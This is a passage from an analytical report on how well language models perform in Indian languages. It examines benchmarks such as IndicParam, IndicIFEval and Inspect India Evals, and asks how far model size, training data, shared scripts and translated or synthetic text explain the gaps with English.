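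OpenAI also says that IndQA should not be used to rank languages, because each language has different questions. The filter makes such a ranking even less reliable. If the older models were good at Hindi but poor at Odia, the filter would have left only very hard Hindi questions but many fairly easy Odia ones. A newer model could then score higher in Odia than in Hindi because its predecessors were worse at Odia.

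IndQA is more useful for comparing later models that were not used in the filtering, if they answer the same questions and have the same grader. It also tests abilities that the multiple-choice tests miss, such as explaining a local custom in Tamil to someone who already knows the region.

### Open-weight and Indian-built models

On IndicParam, the best open-weight model scored close to most of the proprietary ones. DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 43.1 percent, slightly above Claude Haiku 4.5 and 3.5 points above Grok-4-Fast. It was 2 points behind GPT-5 and 15 behind Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it beat GPT-5 in Bodo and Santali. As on IndicMMLU-Pro, the gap between open and proprietary models depends heavily on which models the researchers picked. DeepSeek-V3.2 has 685 billion parameters, far more than an ordinary computer can run.

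Among open models that run on more modest hardware, Llama-3.3-70B averaged 38.6 percent and Gemma-3-27B 37.3. GPT-OSS-120B scored 37.7 with reasoning set to low. None of the 20 models came from an Indian developer, which is a little surprising because the team behind the benchmark has ties to BharatGen, an Indian project with its own 2.9-billion-parameter model.

An Indian-built model appears in *Inspect India Evals* (2026), a framework from India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology that runs on testing software from the UK's AI Safety Institute. One of the framework's six tests uses MMLU questions translated into 15 Indian languages, with English as a baseline. Another has open-ended questions about India's constitution, history, health services, farming policy and state government, and an AI model grades the answers against a rubric. The other four cover social stereotypes,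 including those about caste, and harmful requests, such as asking for help with identity fraud.

The ministry's pilot study covered five open-weight models, including Sarvam-M, a 24-billion-parameter model from the Indian company Sarvam AI. The table gives percentages for the two knowledge tests and for the India Fairness Index, which the framework calculates from four of the six tests.

| Model | Translated MMLU | Knowledge of India | India Fairness Index |
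|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam-M 24B | 46.2 | 60 | 76.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 32.5 | 20 | 83.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 30.0 | 30 | 57.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 80.6 | 10 | 65.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.2 | 20 | 51.6 |

Sarvam-M scored 60 percent on knowledge of India, twice the next best score, but this is weak evidence for building models in India because the pilot used only five questions for that test. The researchers calculated that a difference as large as the one between Sarvam-M and DeepSeek-R1 would arise by chance more than a fifth of the time. The answers were graded by Llama 3.1 8B, which was also one of the models tested and had one of the lower scores.

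The translated MMLU results are based on five questions per language, too few for reliable scores. Llama 3.1 8B scored zero in English and 60 percent in Manipuri, while Qwen 2.5 32B scored 80 percent in English and zero in Hindi. Random guessing among four options would produce five wrong answers about 24 percent of the time, so a single zero means very little.

Combining the languages gives only 80 answers per model, so Sarvam-M's 14-point lead over Gemma 2 could be chance. The evidence is weaker still if the program used the same five questions in every language, because one topic that happened to suit a model could raise its score in all 16 languages.

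The program that scored DeepSeek-R1 at 80.6 percent must have counted fewer than five answers in some languages. The model got 66.7 percent in Assamese and 50 percent in Hindi, Marathi, Tamil and Telugu, and neither score is possible with five answers. If the program skipped answers that it could not read or that the model never finished, 80.6 percent is too high to compare with the other scores.

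The India Fairness Index averages accuracy on translated MMLU, freedom from stereotypes, refusal of harmful requests and safe handling of questions about India's digital public services. It does not measure fairness between languages. Gemma 2 comes first with 83.1 percent even though it answered only a third of the MMLU questions correctly. The paper's abstract gives both Gemma 2 and Sarvam-M an index score of 80 percent, which does not match the results table. The researchers describe the pilot as preliminary and recommend at least 50 questions per test.

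A larger run of *Inspect India Evals* could show whether Sarvam-M outperforms general models of similar size on knowledge of India, but it would need to include newer models to be very informative about 2026. The pilot used Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, which both date from 2024, and included no proprietary model and no open model above 32 billion parameters. The IndicParam comparison is broader but predates Claude Fable 5.2 by about a year. Neither test therefore shows how far today's best open models are from the best proprietary models in Indian languages.

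## Whether model size explains the gaps

Model size is a plausible reason for GPT-4o's 29-point lead over XLM-RoBERTa on IndicMMLU-Pro, but the scores cannot separate its effect from those of other differences. Although OpenAI has never published GPT-4o's size, the model is almost certainly much larger than XLM-RoBERTa, which has at most 550 million parameters. The two models also differ in training text, architecture and training method, and KJ and colleagues probably used different procedures to get answers from them.

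A fair test of size would compare models that have different numbers of parameters but the same training text, tokenizer, architecture and fine-tuning. It would ask them the same questions in the same way, and include English to show whether extra size narrows the language gap or just raises every score.

Such tests are expensive, so most of the evidence comes from model families, meaning several sizes of a model from one developer. Comparing models within a family removes many differences but not all. For instance, a developer may train its larger models on more text, and some of the benefit of the extra data would then look like an effect of size.

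### Larger and smaller models from one family

XLM-RoBERTa provides one of the cleanest comparisons, because Conneau and colleagues trained its two versions, with 270 million and 550 million parameters, on the same text with the same vocabulary. They fine-tuned both on English examples and tested them on the sentence-pair task XNLI and on MLQA, which requires a model to find the answer to a question in a passage. MLQA scores measure how much the model's answer overlaps with the correct one.

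| Test and language | 270 million | 550 million | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI, English | 85.8 | 89.1 | 3.3 |
| XNLI, Hindi | 72.4 | 76.9 | 4.5 |
| XNLI, Urdu | 68.3 | 73.8 | 5.5 |
| MLQA, English | 77.1 | 80.6 | 3.5 |
| MLQA, Hindi | 59.4 | 69.2 | 9.8 |

The larger model did better in every row, and it gained more in Hindi and Urdu than in English. On MLQA, the gap between English and Hindi fell from 17.7 points to 11.4. On XNLI it fell only from 13.4 to 12.2, so the benefit depends on the task.

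For generative models, MMLU-ProX provides the closest comparison to IndicMMLU-Pro. In Hindi, Llama-3.1-70B scored 28 points higher on it than Llama-3.1-8B. That gap within one model family is slightly larger than GPT-4o's 26-point lead over the 8B model on IndicMMLU-Pro. Size could therefore explain a gap as wide as GPT-4o's, though this comparison doesn't show that it did.

IndicParam, the benchmark built from India's exam for university teachers, includes four model families. The table shows average accuracy in Nepali, Gujarati, Marathi and Odia, where random guessing would score 25 percent.

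| Family | 3 to 4 billion | 8 to 12 billion | 27 to 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 28.9 (4B) | 35.6 (12B) | 37.4 (27B) |
| Qwen3 | 29.8 (4B) | – | 37.9 (32B) |
| Llama 3 | 27.1 (3B) | 28.7 (8B) | 38.7 (70B) |
| Aya Expanse | – | 28.1 (8B) | 31.2 (32B) |

Every family's average score improves with size, but at different rates. Gemma 3 makes most of its gain between 4 and 12 billion parameters, while Llama improves little between 3 and 8 billion. The Llama models also come from three releases (3.2, 3.1 and 3.3), so they differ in more than size. Scores in individual languages are less regular. In Gujarati, Gemma 3 scored 33.8 percent at 12B and 31.1 at 27B, a drop that could be chance on a test of about 1,000 questions.

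The figures for Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.3-70B and Aya-32B differ from the published ones because Maheshwari and colleagues appear to have put the wrong model names on four rows of results. They report 31.2 for Qwen3-32B, lower than Gemma 3 27B, and call this counter-intuitive. But they also report separate scores for factual and language questions, and these don't match the overall scores. Factual questions make up 99.4 percent of the Gujarati set, yet Qwen3-32B scores 35.9 percent on them and only 28.4 percent overall.

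The properly weighted average of Qwen3-32B's scores on the two kinds of question matches the scores printed for Llama-3.3-70B to within about a tenth of a point in all four languages. The same calculation matches Llama-3.3-70B to the row labelled Qwen3-30B-A3B, Qwen3-30B-A3B to the Aya-32B row, and Aya-32B to the Qwen3-32B row. With the names corrected, Qwen3-32B is half a point ahead of Gemma 3 27B, so the apparent upset disappears. Llama-3.3-70B's Marathi score also rises from 40.8 to 43.5.

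In other cases, a smaller model still beats a larger one after the correction. Gemma 3 12B is more than 4 points ahead of Aya-32B, which has nearly three times as many parameters. Gemma 3 27B also beats Llama 4 Scout, by 37.4 to 35.5. Scout has 109 billion parameters, but it is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 17 billion of them for each token, so it is larger than Gemma only by total parameter count.

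### What a correlation across 20 models can show

Across all 20 of their models, Maheshwari and colleagues also found a correlation between size and accuracy of 0.91 for factual questions and 0.73 for language questions. Squaring these figures shows that a straight line based on size would account for 83 percent of the variation in accuracy between models on factual questions and 53 percent on language questions. On this evidence, size matters more for knowledge than for command of the language.

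This contrast is doubtful. Four of the 20 models are proprietary and have no published parameter counts, and the paper does not give the sizes it used for them. For the 16 open-weight models, the published scores correlate with the logarithm of model size at about 0.89 for both kinds of question. Each tenfold increase in parameters goes with about 6 more points on factual questions and 7 on language questions. The weaker result for language questions therefore seems to depend on the proprietary models or on how the paper measured size.

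Another weakness of the language averages is that they weight all languages equally, so Gujarati's six language questions count as much as Rajasthani's 330 or so. The paper says Mistral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, beats many larger models on language questions, and Mistral-Small's average of 42.7 percent is above Gemma 3 27B's 40.9. But Mistral-Small answered five of the six Gujarati questions correctly and Gemma answered none. Without Gujarati, Gemma leads by 45.0 to 38.6.

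Even a reliable correlation of 0.9 would not show that adding parameters causes the improvement. Companies that can afford to build very large models can usually also afford more training text and more fine-tuning, so the correlation may reflect these as well as size. Models of the same size also score differently. Qwen3-32B and Aya-32B, for example, are 4.5 points apart on factual questions.

Given the correlation, one could make a fair guess at an open model's IndicParam score from its size alone. But IndicParam has no English version, so the correlation cannot show whether larger models have smaller gaps between English and Indian languages.

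### Following instructions in 14 languages

*IndicIFEval* (Jayakumar, Khan and colleagues, 2026) did include English. The benchmark tests whether models follow instructions that a program can check, such as writing three paragraphs, using a given word twice or replying in JSON, a structured data format. It covers Assamese, Bengali, Gujarati, Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Nepali, Odia, Punjabi, Sanskrit, Tamil, Telugu and Urdu, with around 800 prompts per language.

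Half of the benchmark comes from IFEval, an existing English test. The team adapted its prompts to India (for example, by replacing the US president with the Indian prime minister), dropped those that would not translate well, and translated the remaining 490. One native speaker per language checked the translations. Comparisons between languages use only the 321 prompts that passed in all 14. A model earns credit for a prompt only if it follows every instruction in it.

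The table shows the percentage of these prompts that each model handled correctly.

| Model | English | Average of 14 Indian languages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 65.4 | 25.8 | 39.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 85.0 | 54.3 | 30.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 88.2 | 62.7 | 25.5 |
| Qwen3 14B | 87.8 | 71.1 | 16.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 87.2 | 72.8 | 14.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 65.1 | 26.1 | 39.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 81.9 | 60.1 | 21.8 |
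| Gemma 3 12B | 86.0 | 73.6 | 12.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.2 | 76.1 | 12.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 54.2 | 18.3 | 35.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.6 | 26.9 | 50.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.6 | 38.2 | 43.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.5 | 60.6 | 27.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91.6 | 72.0 | 19.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 91.9 | 79.8 | 12.1 |
| GPT-5 | 95.0 | 88.9 | 6.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 95.3 | 90.0 | 5.3 |

Qwen3 and Gemma 3 provide the best evidence here that larger models have smaller language gaps. Qwen3's gap between English and the Indian languages shrinks from about 40 points at 0.6 billion parameters to 14 at 32 billion. Above 8 billion, the English score stops rising, so all of the narrowing comes from gains in the Indian languages. The weakest languages gain most. Between 4 and 27 billion parameters, Gemma 3 improves by 10 points in Hindi and 31 in Odia. Even so, the 27-billion model scores 19 points lower in Odia and 23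 lower in Sanskrit than in English, compared with 3 lower in Hindi.

A larger model can also have a larger gap. Llama's gap grew from 36 points at 1 billion parameters to 51 points at 3 billion, because its English score rose by 23 points and its Indian-language average by only 9.

Jayakumar and colleagues found that scores level off at around 12 to 14 billion parameters. Doubling Qwen3's size from there added less than 2 points in the Indian languages, and doubling Gemma 3's added 2.5. But this threshold doesn't apply to every model. Llama 3.1 70B scored about the same as Gemma 3 4B, which has roughly one seventeenth as many parameters. Size also can't explain why the later Llama 3.3 70B scored 11 points higher than Llama 3.1 70B in the Indian languages and 3 points higher in English.

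Thinking modes also help without adding parameters. Jayakumar and colleagues tested this only on Qwen3, using six sizes that can run with thinking on or off. Turning it on raised scores by about 5 to 8 points and narrowed the gap to English at every size except 0.6B, where the gap barely changed. For a 14B model, thinking helped more than doubling its parameters, though it makes each reply slower and more expensive.

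The type of instruction also matters. Models were good at keeping to a format and avoiding a forbidden word, but much worse at including a required one. When a prompt in an Indian language asked for a reply in English, they often replied in the language of the prompt. NVIDIA and AI4Bharat found a faulty letter-counting program in this benchmark, so a small part of the gap may come from the scoring.

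For the other half of the benchmark, Jayakumar and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 write prompts based on texts originally written in each language. Each prompt included a requirement about keywords, the first word, or the number of sentences or paragraphs. Size made less difference here. Gemma 3 scored 60.2 percent at 4B and 63.3 at 27B, while Qwen3 fell from 70.0 at 14B to 66.0 at 32B. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini both scored about 76. These prompts have no English version, so the results can't be used to test whether size affects the language gap.

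### The curse of multilinguality

Many of the older models divide a small number of parameters among many languages. Conneau and colleagues called the resulting loss of performance the "curse of multilinguality". They trained models of the same size on Wikipedia text in 7, 15, 30, 60 and 100 languages and compared their results on XNLI.

Training on 15 languages instead of 7 raised scores, especially in languages with little text of their own, through cross-lingual transfer, in which training on one language improves a model's ability in another. Beyond 15, each language got a smaller share of the model's capacity, and scores fell in all of them. Average accuracy was 71.8 percent with 7 languages and 67.7 percent with 100.

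To test whether capacity was the problem, the researchers made the models wider as they added languages, which partly relieved the curse. They lengthened the list of numbers that represents each token from 768 to 960 for 30 languages, and to 1,152 for 100. The wider 30-language model caught up with the 7-language one, but the 100-language model did not. Conneau and colleagues attribute this to its vocabulary, which was still fixed at 150,000 tokens for all 100 languages.

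### How much extra size a language needs

Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that relate a model's performance to its size and training data. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, fitted one for multilingual models. They trained models with 10 million to 8 billion parameters on mixtures of up to 50 languages, giving each language in a mixture the same amount of training. Their measure is loss, which is lower when a model predicts unseen text better:

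loss = L∞ + A × K^φ / N^α + B × K^ψ / D^β

K is the number of languages, N the number of parameters, and D the number of training tokens per language. L∞ is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and data. The middle term is the loss from limited capacity, and the last term is the loss from limited data. A, B, α and β are positive constants.

The exponents φ and ψ describe how the capacity and data terms change as a developer adds languages. Longpre and colleagues estimate φ at 0.11, so the capacity term grows slowly with each added language, which is the curse of multilinguality. They estimate ψ at −0.04, so the data term shrinks slightly because of cross-lingual transfer, in which training on one language improves performance in others.

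If a developer multiplies the number of languages by r and wants the loss in each language to stay the same, the capacity term stays constant if N^α grows as fast as K^φ. The number of parameters must therefore grow by a factor of r^(φ/α). By the same reasoning, the tokens per language must change by a factor of r^(ψ/β). Longpre and colleagues calculate that four times as many languages require 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the total training tokens, or 32 percent fewer tokens per language.

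Those figures imply that φ/α is about 0.24 and ψ/β about −0.27. Expanding an 8-billion-parameter model from 11 Indian languages to all 22 scheduled languages would therefore multiply its parameters by 2^0.24, or 1.18, to about 9.5 billion. The total number of tokens would rise by about 65 percent, and the amount of computation would nearly double. Adding one language to the original 11 would take about 2 percent more parameters, or some 170 million. In a model that already covers 50 languages, one more would take about 0.5 percent more parameters.

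The data requirement is much harder to meet than the size requirement. The formula assumes that every language gets equal training and doesn't account for text becoming less useful each time it is repeated. FineWeb2 has about 1.5 billion words of Marathi and 0.8 million of Bodo, so a developer would have to repeat the Bodo text more than 1,900 times to match one pass through the Marathi. The formula also predicts loss, which doesn't translate directly into exam scores, and nobody has shown that it holds for models as large as today's frontier models.

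Within the range the law covers, crowding appears to be a fairly modest handicap. A 50-language model would need about 2.6 times as many parameters as a single-language model to keep the capacity term the same. The open models in the IndicMMLU-Pro comparison range from about 37 million to 8 billion parameters, a factor of more than 200, so their differences in total size are likely to matter much more than the number of languages each one covers.

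A mathematical result also counts against the idea that a model must run out of room for languages. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (Bafna, Verma and colleagues, 2026) examines how long embeddings, the lists of numbers that models use to represent meaning, must be to meet two conditions: each word lies closer to its translations than to any word with a different meaning, and each language keeps the same pattern of similarities between concepts.

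Their solution joins two lists of numbers, one for the concept and a short one for the language. The length of the second list has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages, and about 30 extra numbers would be enough for 7,000 languages. The smaller XLM-RoBERTa already uses 768 numbers per token.

Bafna and colleagues conclude that data and training conditions cause the curse seen in practice, and in their small experiments its severity varied with those conditions. Their proof shows that a good arrangement exists, but not that training will find it. The proof also covers only how a model represents meaning. A model still needs parameters to store each language's words and grammar, and the facts an exam might test.

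Adding languages later in training seems to do little harm except in very small models. *English is Not All You Need* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models of several sizes on mathematics problems and on API calling, in which a model issues commands to other software. As the number of training languages grew, results generally improved or held steady, and languages with little text benefited most. The only clear decline was in API calling with the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3, which improved up to four or five languages and then got slightly worse. The 1.7B and 8B versions did not decline in this way.

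## Whether training data explains the gaps

Training text varies between models even more than size does. The first IndicBERT learned from about 8.8 billion tokens. Maheshwari and colleagues put the training text of Alibaba's Qwen3 models at roughly 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages, about 4,000 times as much. Only a small part of that is likely to be in Indian languages, but the English text could matter too, because a model asked about physics in Hindi may be able to use facts it learned from English.

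### How much text there is

Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, is the usual source for large training collections. English was the main language of 40.6 percent of the pages in its July 2026 crawl, according to *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026). *Chitrakshara* (2026), which describes a collection of text and images from Indian-language websites, puts English at around 46 percent of the archive, Hindi at 0.2 percent and all Indian languages together at about 1 percent.

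The imbalance is larger after cleaning. For *FineWeb2*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025) sorted almost 100 Common Crawl snapshots by language and removed duplicates and low-quality pages, which left 11.2 billion words of Hindi. FineWeb, the English counterpart, has more than 14 trillion words, about 1,250 times as many.

The table divides the FineWeb2 word counts by the number of mother-tongue speakers in India's 2011 census.

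| Language | Words in FineWeb2 (millions) | Speakers in India (millions) | Words per speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | 1,937 | 69.0 | 28 |
| Hindi | 11,174 | 528.3 | 21 |
| Marathi | 1,541 | 83.0 | 19 |
| Telugu | 891 | 81.1 | 11 |
| Odia | 334 | 37.5 | 9 |
| Maithili | 14 | 13.6 | 1 |
| Bodo | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Santali | 0.8 | 7.4 | 0.1 |

These ratios are rough. Tamil also has speakers in Sri Lanka and elsewhere, so its actual figure is lower. Counting only the 322 million people who named Hindi itself would raise Hindi's figure to 35. Word counts are also hard to compare across languages, because a single Tamil or Telugu word often expresses what takes several words in Hindi. These problems don't change the overall picture much. Swedish has roughly 10 million speakers, fewer than Maithili, but about 2,500 times as much text. Its 35.7 billion words are more than the combined total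 for the twelve largest Indian languages in FineWeb2.

For the smallest languages, the training text is often narrow as well as scarce. In 70 percent of FineWeb2's 1,868 language-script combinations, more than half the documents come from Bible or Wikipedia sites. A model can learn much of a language's grammar from a Bible translation, but very little about topics such as state government.

Public collections are only a stand-in for the text that the leading developers use. OpenAI has not published how much Hindi or Odia went into GPT-4o, and it may have used licensed books or machine-generated text that no public crawl contains. Some Indian developers keep their text private too. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* lists the corpora behind Sarvam-1, Param-1 and Param-2 as closed. The developers of these models report totals of 2 to 2.8 trillion tokens, but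 each counted with its own tokenizer, so even the totals are hard to compare.

### One encoder, two corpora

Doddapaneni and colleagues came closest to a controlled experiment on the older models. They trained one version of their second IndicBERT on the first one's corpus and another on a new corpus 2.4 times as large. The average IndicXTREME score across 20 languages was 46.4 with the old corpus and 57.8 with the new one.

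| Language | Old corpus (million tokens) | New corpus (million tokens) | Score with old | Score with new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 1,860 | 6,107 | 58.1 | 68.6 |
| Bengali | 836 | 926 | 57.2 | 69.1 |
| Punjabi | 773 | 732 | 63.4 | 68.9 |
| Tamil | 582 | 476 | 53.6 | 68.0 |
| Marathi | 551 | 795 | 61.9 | 67.4 |
| Odia | 107 | 122 | 63.5 | 70.2 |
| Urdu | 0 | 667 | 24.0 | 72.0 |

Urdu has by far the largest gain because the old corpus contained no Urdu. The model trained on that corpus scored 34.0 percent in Urdu on the sentence-pair task, where guessing would score 33, and 52.9 percent on judging whether a review was positive, where guessing would score 50. The model trained on the new corpus scored 65.7 and 89.0 percent. Because the comparison is between having no Urdu text and having some, it is weak evidence of what happens when a language that already has 500 million tokens gets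 500 million more.

Urdu alone accounts for 2.4 of the 11.4 points in the average gain. Without it, the averages are 47.6 and 57.0.

Tamil's improvement is harder to explain by the amount of training data. The new corpus had 18 percent less Tamil text than the old one, yet the Tamil score rose by 14.4 points, the largest gain of any language already in the old corpus. Punjabi also had less text in the new corpus, and its score rose too.

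The choice of tasks partly explains why some languages gained more than others. Two of the nine tasks use commands to Amazon's voice assistant and cover only seven languages. On the one that tests whether a model recognizes what the user wants, the model trained on the old corpus averaged 25.8 percent and the model trained on the new corpus averaged 78.8. Six of the seven languages were in the old corpus, and all six gained 10 to 15 points overall. The five old-corpus languages without these tasks gained only 5 to 7. A language's gain is therefore predicted much better by the tasks it was tested on than by the amount of new text added for it.

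But Tamil improved on other tasks as well, from 68.5 to 73.9 on sentence pairs and from 34.4 to 43.5 on reading comprehension. More Tamil text can't be the cause. The amount of English grew more than fivefold, which may matter because the researchers fine-tuned both models on English examples. They also added twelve languages and had people check that the source websites were genuine. The vocabulary may have changed too. The experiment is good evidence that the training corpus matters, but much weaker evidence that this is because of the amount of text in each language.

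### Whether more text means higher accuracy

Models don't do best on IndicParam in the languages with the most words, which suggests that the amount of text isn't the only factor. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 54.2 percent in Dogri, which has 0.6 million words in FineWeb2, and 52.0 percent in Nepali, which has 1.6 billion.

Across the ten IndicParam languages with a published word count, the rank correlation between word count and accuracy is 0.20 for Gemini and 0.32 for GPT-5. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that ordering the languages by word count and by accuracy gives the same list.

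That is a poor fit, but it doesn't refute the claim. Ten languages are very few, and a measured value of 0.2 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.7. The larger problem is that every language has its own exam. Suppose that ability varies between languages with a standard deviation of a, and exam difficulty varies independently with a standard deviation of b. Then, roughly:

observed correlation = true correlation × a / √(a² + b²)

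If difficulty varied twice as much as ability, even a perfect relationship between text and ability would appear as a correlation of 0.45.

IndicMMLU-Pro allows a better test, because GPT-4o answered the same translated questions in all nine languages.

| Language | Words in FineWeb2 (millions) | GPT-4o, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 11,174 | 44.8 |
| Bengali | 6,154 | 44.4 |
| Urdu | 2,733 | 44.2 |
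| Tamil | 1,937 | 38.5 |
| Marathi | 1,541 | 42.2 |
| Gujarati | 934 | 41.8 |
| Telugu | 891 | 41.3 |
| Kannada | 749 | 39.0 |
| Punjabi | 523 | 40.6 |

Here the rank correlation is 0.73. Tamil is the only language far out of place, and without it the figure is 0.98. GPT-4o mini's scores in the same eight languages give 0.93. (Its Tamil score is the one that looks like an error.)

It would be a mistake to read all of this as the effect of training text on GPT-4o.

 

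The translation program also learned from unequal amounts of text, so it may have introduced more errors into the Punjabi questions than the Hindi ones. The difference in scores is also small relative to the difference in text. Hindi has 21 times as much text as Punjabi, and GPT-4o scores 4.2 points higher in Hindi, or about one point for each doubling.

NVIDIA and AI4Bharat directly varied the amount of Indian-language text in the training data. They continued training a partly trained NVIDIA model on another 200 billion tokens, of which 10, 20 or 30 percent were in twelve Indian languages. The table gives average scores on the exam benchmark MILU and on translated versions of MMLU-Pro and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The last column also includes a translated science test.

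| Indian-language text added | MILU | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K | Mean of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 46.8 | 33.5 | 44.1 | 45.5 |
| 20 billion tokens | 58.8 | 41.9 | 69.5 | 63.1 |
| 40 billion tokens | 60.2 | 43.0 | 71.4 | 64.6 |
| 60 billion tokens | 61.1 | 43.8 | 72.3 | 65.6 |

Scores rose with more Indian-language text, but the gains shrank sharply. The first 20 billion tokens accompanied a gain of 17.6 points, the next 20 billion a gain of 1.5, and the last a gain of 1.0. The first gain probably overstates the effect of Indian-language text, because the 10 percent version also received 180 billion other tokens that the starting model lacked. Each setting had one training run, so the two smaller gains could be partly due to chance.

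Diminishing returns from additional text help explain how Claude Fable 5.2 can score within a point of its English result in Hindi on translated MMLU, even though the web has hundreds of English pages for every Hindi one. A model may do well in a language once it has enough text, even if it has much more in English. Bodo and Santali, with under a million words each, are far below the range this experiment covered.

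### Help from related languages and shared scripts

A model can also improve in one language by training on text in others, which is called cross-lingual transfer. Hindi and Marathi share many words and much of their grammar, and both use Devanagari, so a model that has learned a word in one may recognize it in the other. This effect is unusually easy to see in the two IndicBERT corpora.

The table shows scores on IndicXTREME's translation-finding task, the one without fine-tuning. Guessing would be right about 0.1 percent of the time. The old corpus had no text in any of the five languages below. The last column shows scores for a third model, which Doddapaneni and colleagues trained on the new corpus after converting the Indian scripts to Devanagari.

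| Language | Usual script | Old corpus | New corpus | New corpus in one script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maithili | Devanagari | 23.4 | 38.1 | 79.2 |
| Nepali | Devanagari | 16.0 | 79.9 | 73.8 |
| Sanskrit | Devanagari | 9.5 | 30.4 | 36.9 |
| Santali | Ol Chiki | 0.7 | 19.9 | 24.9 |
| Urdu | Perso-Arabic | 0.2 | 87.0 | 92.3 |

With the old corpus, the model found nearly a quarter of the Maithili translations without training on Maithili. It found almost none in Urdu, although Urdu is much closer to Hindi than Maithili is. The obvious difference is the script. A model that has seen Hindi words only in Devanagari has no way to match them to the same words in Perso-Arabic letters.

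Maithili's rise from 38.1 to 79.2 is similar evidence. Its text was already in Devanagari, so the conversion mainly affected it by putting Bengali, Gujarati and other related languages in the same script. Using a single script raised the average score across all tasks and languages from 57.8 to 60.3, but the score for finding names in text fell from 73.2 to 66.6.

The language used for fine-tuning matters too. When the researchers fine-tuned on Hindi examples instead of English ones, scores in the Indian languages rose by 3.5 points for finding names and by 10.6 points for picking out details, such as a time or place, in voice commands.

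Among newer models, the usual example of transfer is Gemini 2.5 Flash in Rajasthani. Although Maheshwari and colleagues give no FineWeb2 word count for Rajasthani, Gemini scored nearly 9 points above its overall average in the language. They attribute this to Rajasthani's closeness to Hindi.

This is plausible, but the other models' scores don't fit it well. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 presumably also trained on plenty of Hindi, yet GPT-5 scored 44.6 in Rajasthani, almost exactly its overall average, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 40.1, three points below its own. Gemini may have trained on some Rajasthani text, or had an advantage on this particular exam.

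The missing word count doesn't prove that there was no text, either. Penedo and colleagues note that language-detection programs confuse closely related languages, and that a program with no label for a language will discard pages in that language or label them as another. Some Rajasthani pages could easily be in the Hindi collection. If so, part of what looks like transfer from Hindi is ordinary training on Rajasthani.

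A shared script is not enough to ensure good performance. Bodo uses Devanagari, as Hindi does, but belongs to a different language family, and GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini all did worst in it on IndicParam. A separate script is not always a serious handicap either. On a sentence-pair test by Aggarwal and colleagues, MuRIL scored 76 percent in Odia and 71 in Hindi after the same fine-tuning on each language. They attribute Odia's low average across models to its not sharing a script with another language in the test, but that average includes one model that had never trained on Odia and another whose Odia training run seems to have failed.

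### Translated and synthetic text

Developers who run out of text can train on the same text repeatedly, but *BhashaKritika* (Manoj, Rachamalla and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which models started to get worse after about four passes. Developers can instead create text by translating English documents or having a language model write new documents.

An early attempt, *Pretraining Language Models Using Translationese* (2024), used machine translation to turn 5 billion tokens of English into Hindi and Gujarati. Manoj and colleagues produced 540 billion tokens in ten Indian languages. For about 70 percent of this, they gave a language model an English web document and had it write a textbook entry, story or blog post from it. After people compared samples written directly in each language with samples written in English and then translated, the team used their ratings to choose direct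 writing for every language except Kannada. They report that a model with 1 billion parameters, trained from scratch on synthetic text, closely matched one trained on real text.

NVIDIA and AI4Bharat compared the two kinds of text in a larger model. They started from a model that scored 47.1 on MILU and trained each version on 100 billion tokens, 45 billion of them in Indian languages. With ordinary web and PDF text, the model scored 61.7 to 62.1, depending on the source. With only translated English Wikipedia and related pages, it scored 60.8. A mixture of all of these scored highest, at 63.3.

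They then made a corpus of 2.8 trillion tokens by translating English documents into all 22 scheduled languages. When they replaced part of the public text with it, the MILU score rose only from 63.2 to 64.5, while the GSM8K score rose from 67.7 to 75.7. The difference is probably because MILU has many questions about India, and translated English documents add few facts about India. A worked mathematics problem is just as useful after translation.

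The new corpus has far more text in the smallest languages. For example, it has 18.7 billion tokens of Bodo, while FineWeb2 has 0.8 million words. It is not yet clear whether this text is good enough, because the training experiments covered only the twelve larger languages, and the researchers have not yet established that their automatic quality scores agree with native speakers' judgments in the other ten.

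Training on bad translations can make a model worse. When Doddapaneni and colleagues translated their whole corpus into English and trained IndicBERT on the resulting pairs, its average score fell from 57.8 to 54.9. They blame the quality of the translations, which came from an older program.

### Missing knowledge and failure to reach it

A model can fail a question in Odia because it never learned the answer, or because it learned the answer from English and can't retrieve it when asked in Odia. More text about Odisha would help with the first problem, while the second may only require the model to understand Odia better.

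One way to tell them apart is to translate the question into English. If the model then succeeds, it already had the knowledge and skill the question requires. Aggarwal and colleagues tested four encoders this way, all fine-tuned on English. The averages below come from their scores in individual languages.

| Model | Tested in the Indian language | Translated into English first |
|---|---|---|
| MuRIL (8 languages) | 71.1 | 70.1 |
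| XLM-RoBERTa | 67.8 | 69.6 |
| mBERT | 55.7 | 65.9 |
| IndicBERT, first version | 55.0 | 65.8 |

The MuRIL row leaves out Gujarati, Malayalam and Tamil, where at least one of its two scores was close to chance and probably reflects a failed run. Translation made little difference for MuRIL and XLM-RoBERTa. The two weaker models gained about 10 points, which means that much of their difficulty was in reading the sentences. mBERT gained the most in Odia, rising from 34 percent, about chance, to 60 percent.

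Translation slightly inflated the models' scores here because the test sentences were originally English. Translating them back tends to restore familiar wording, which would not happen with a sentence first written in Odia. On a similar test, translation closed only a small part of GPT-3.5 Turbo's gap between Urdu and English.
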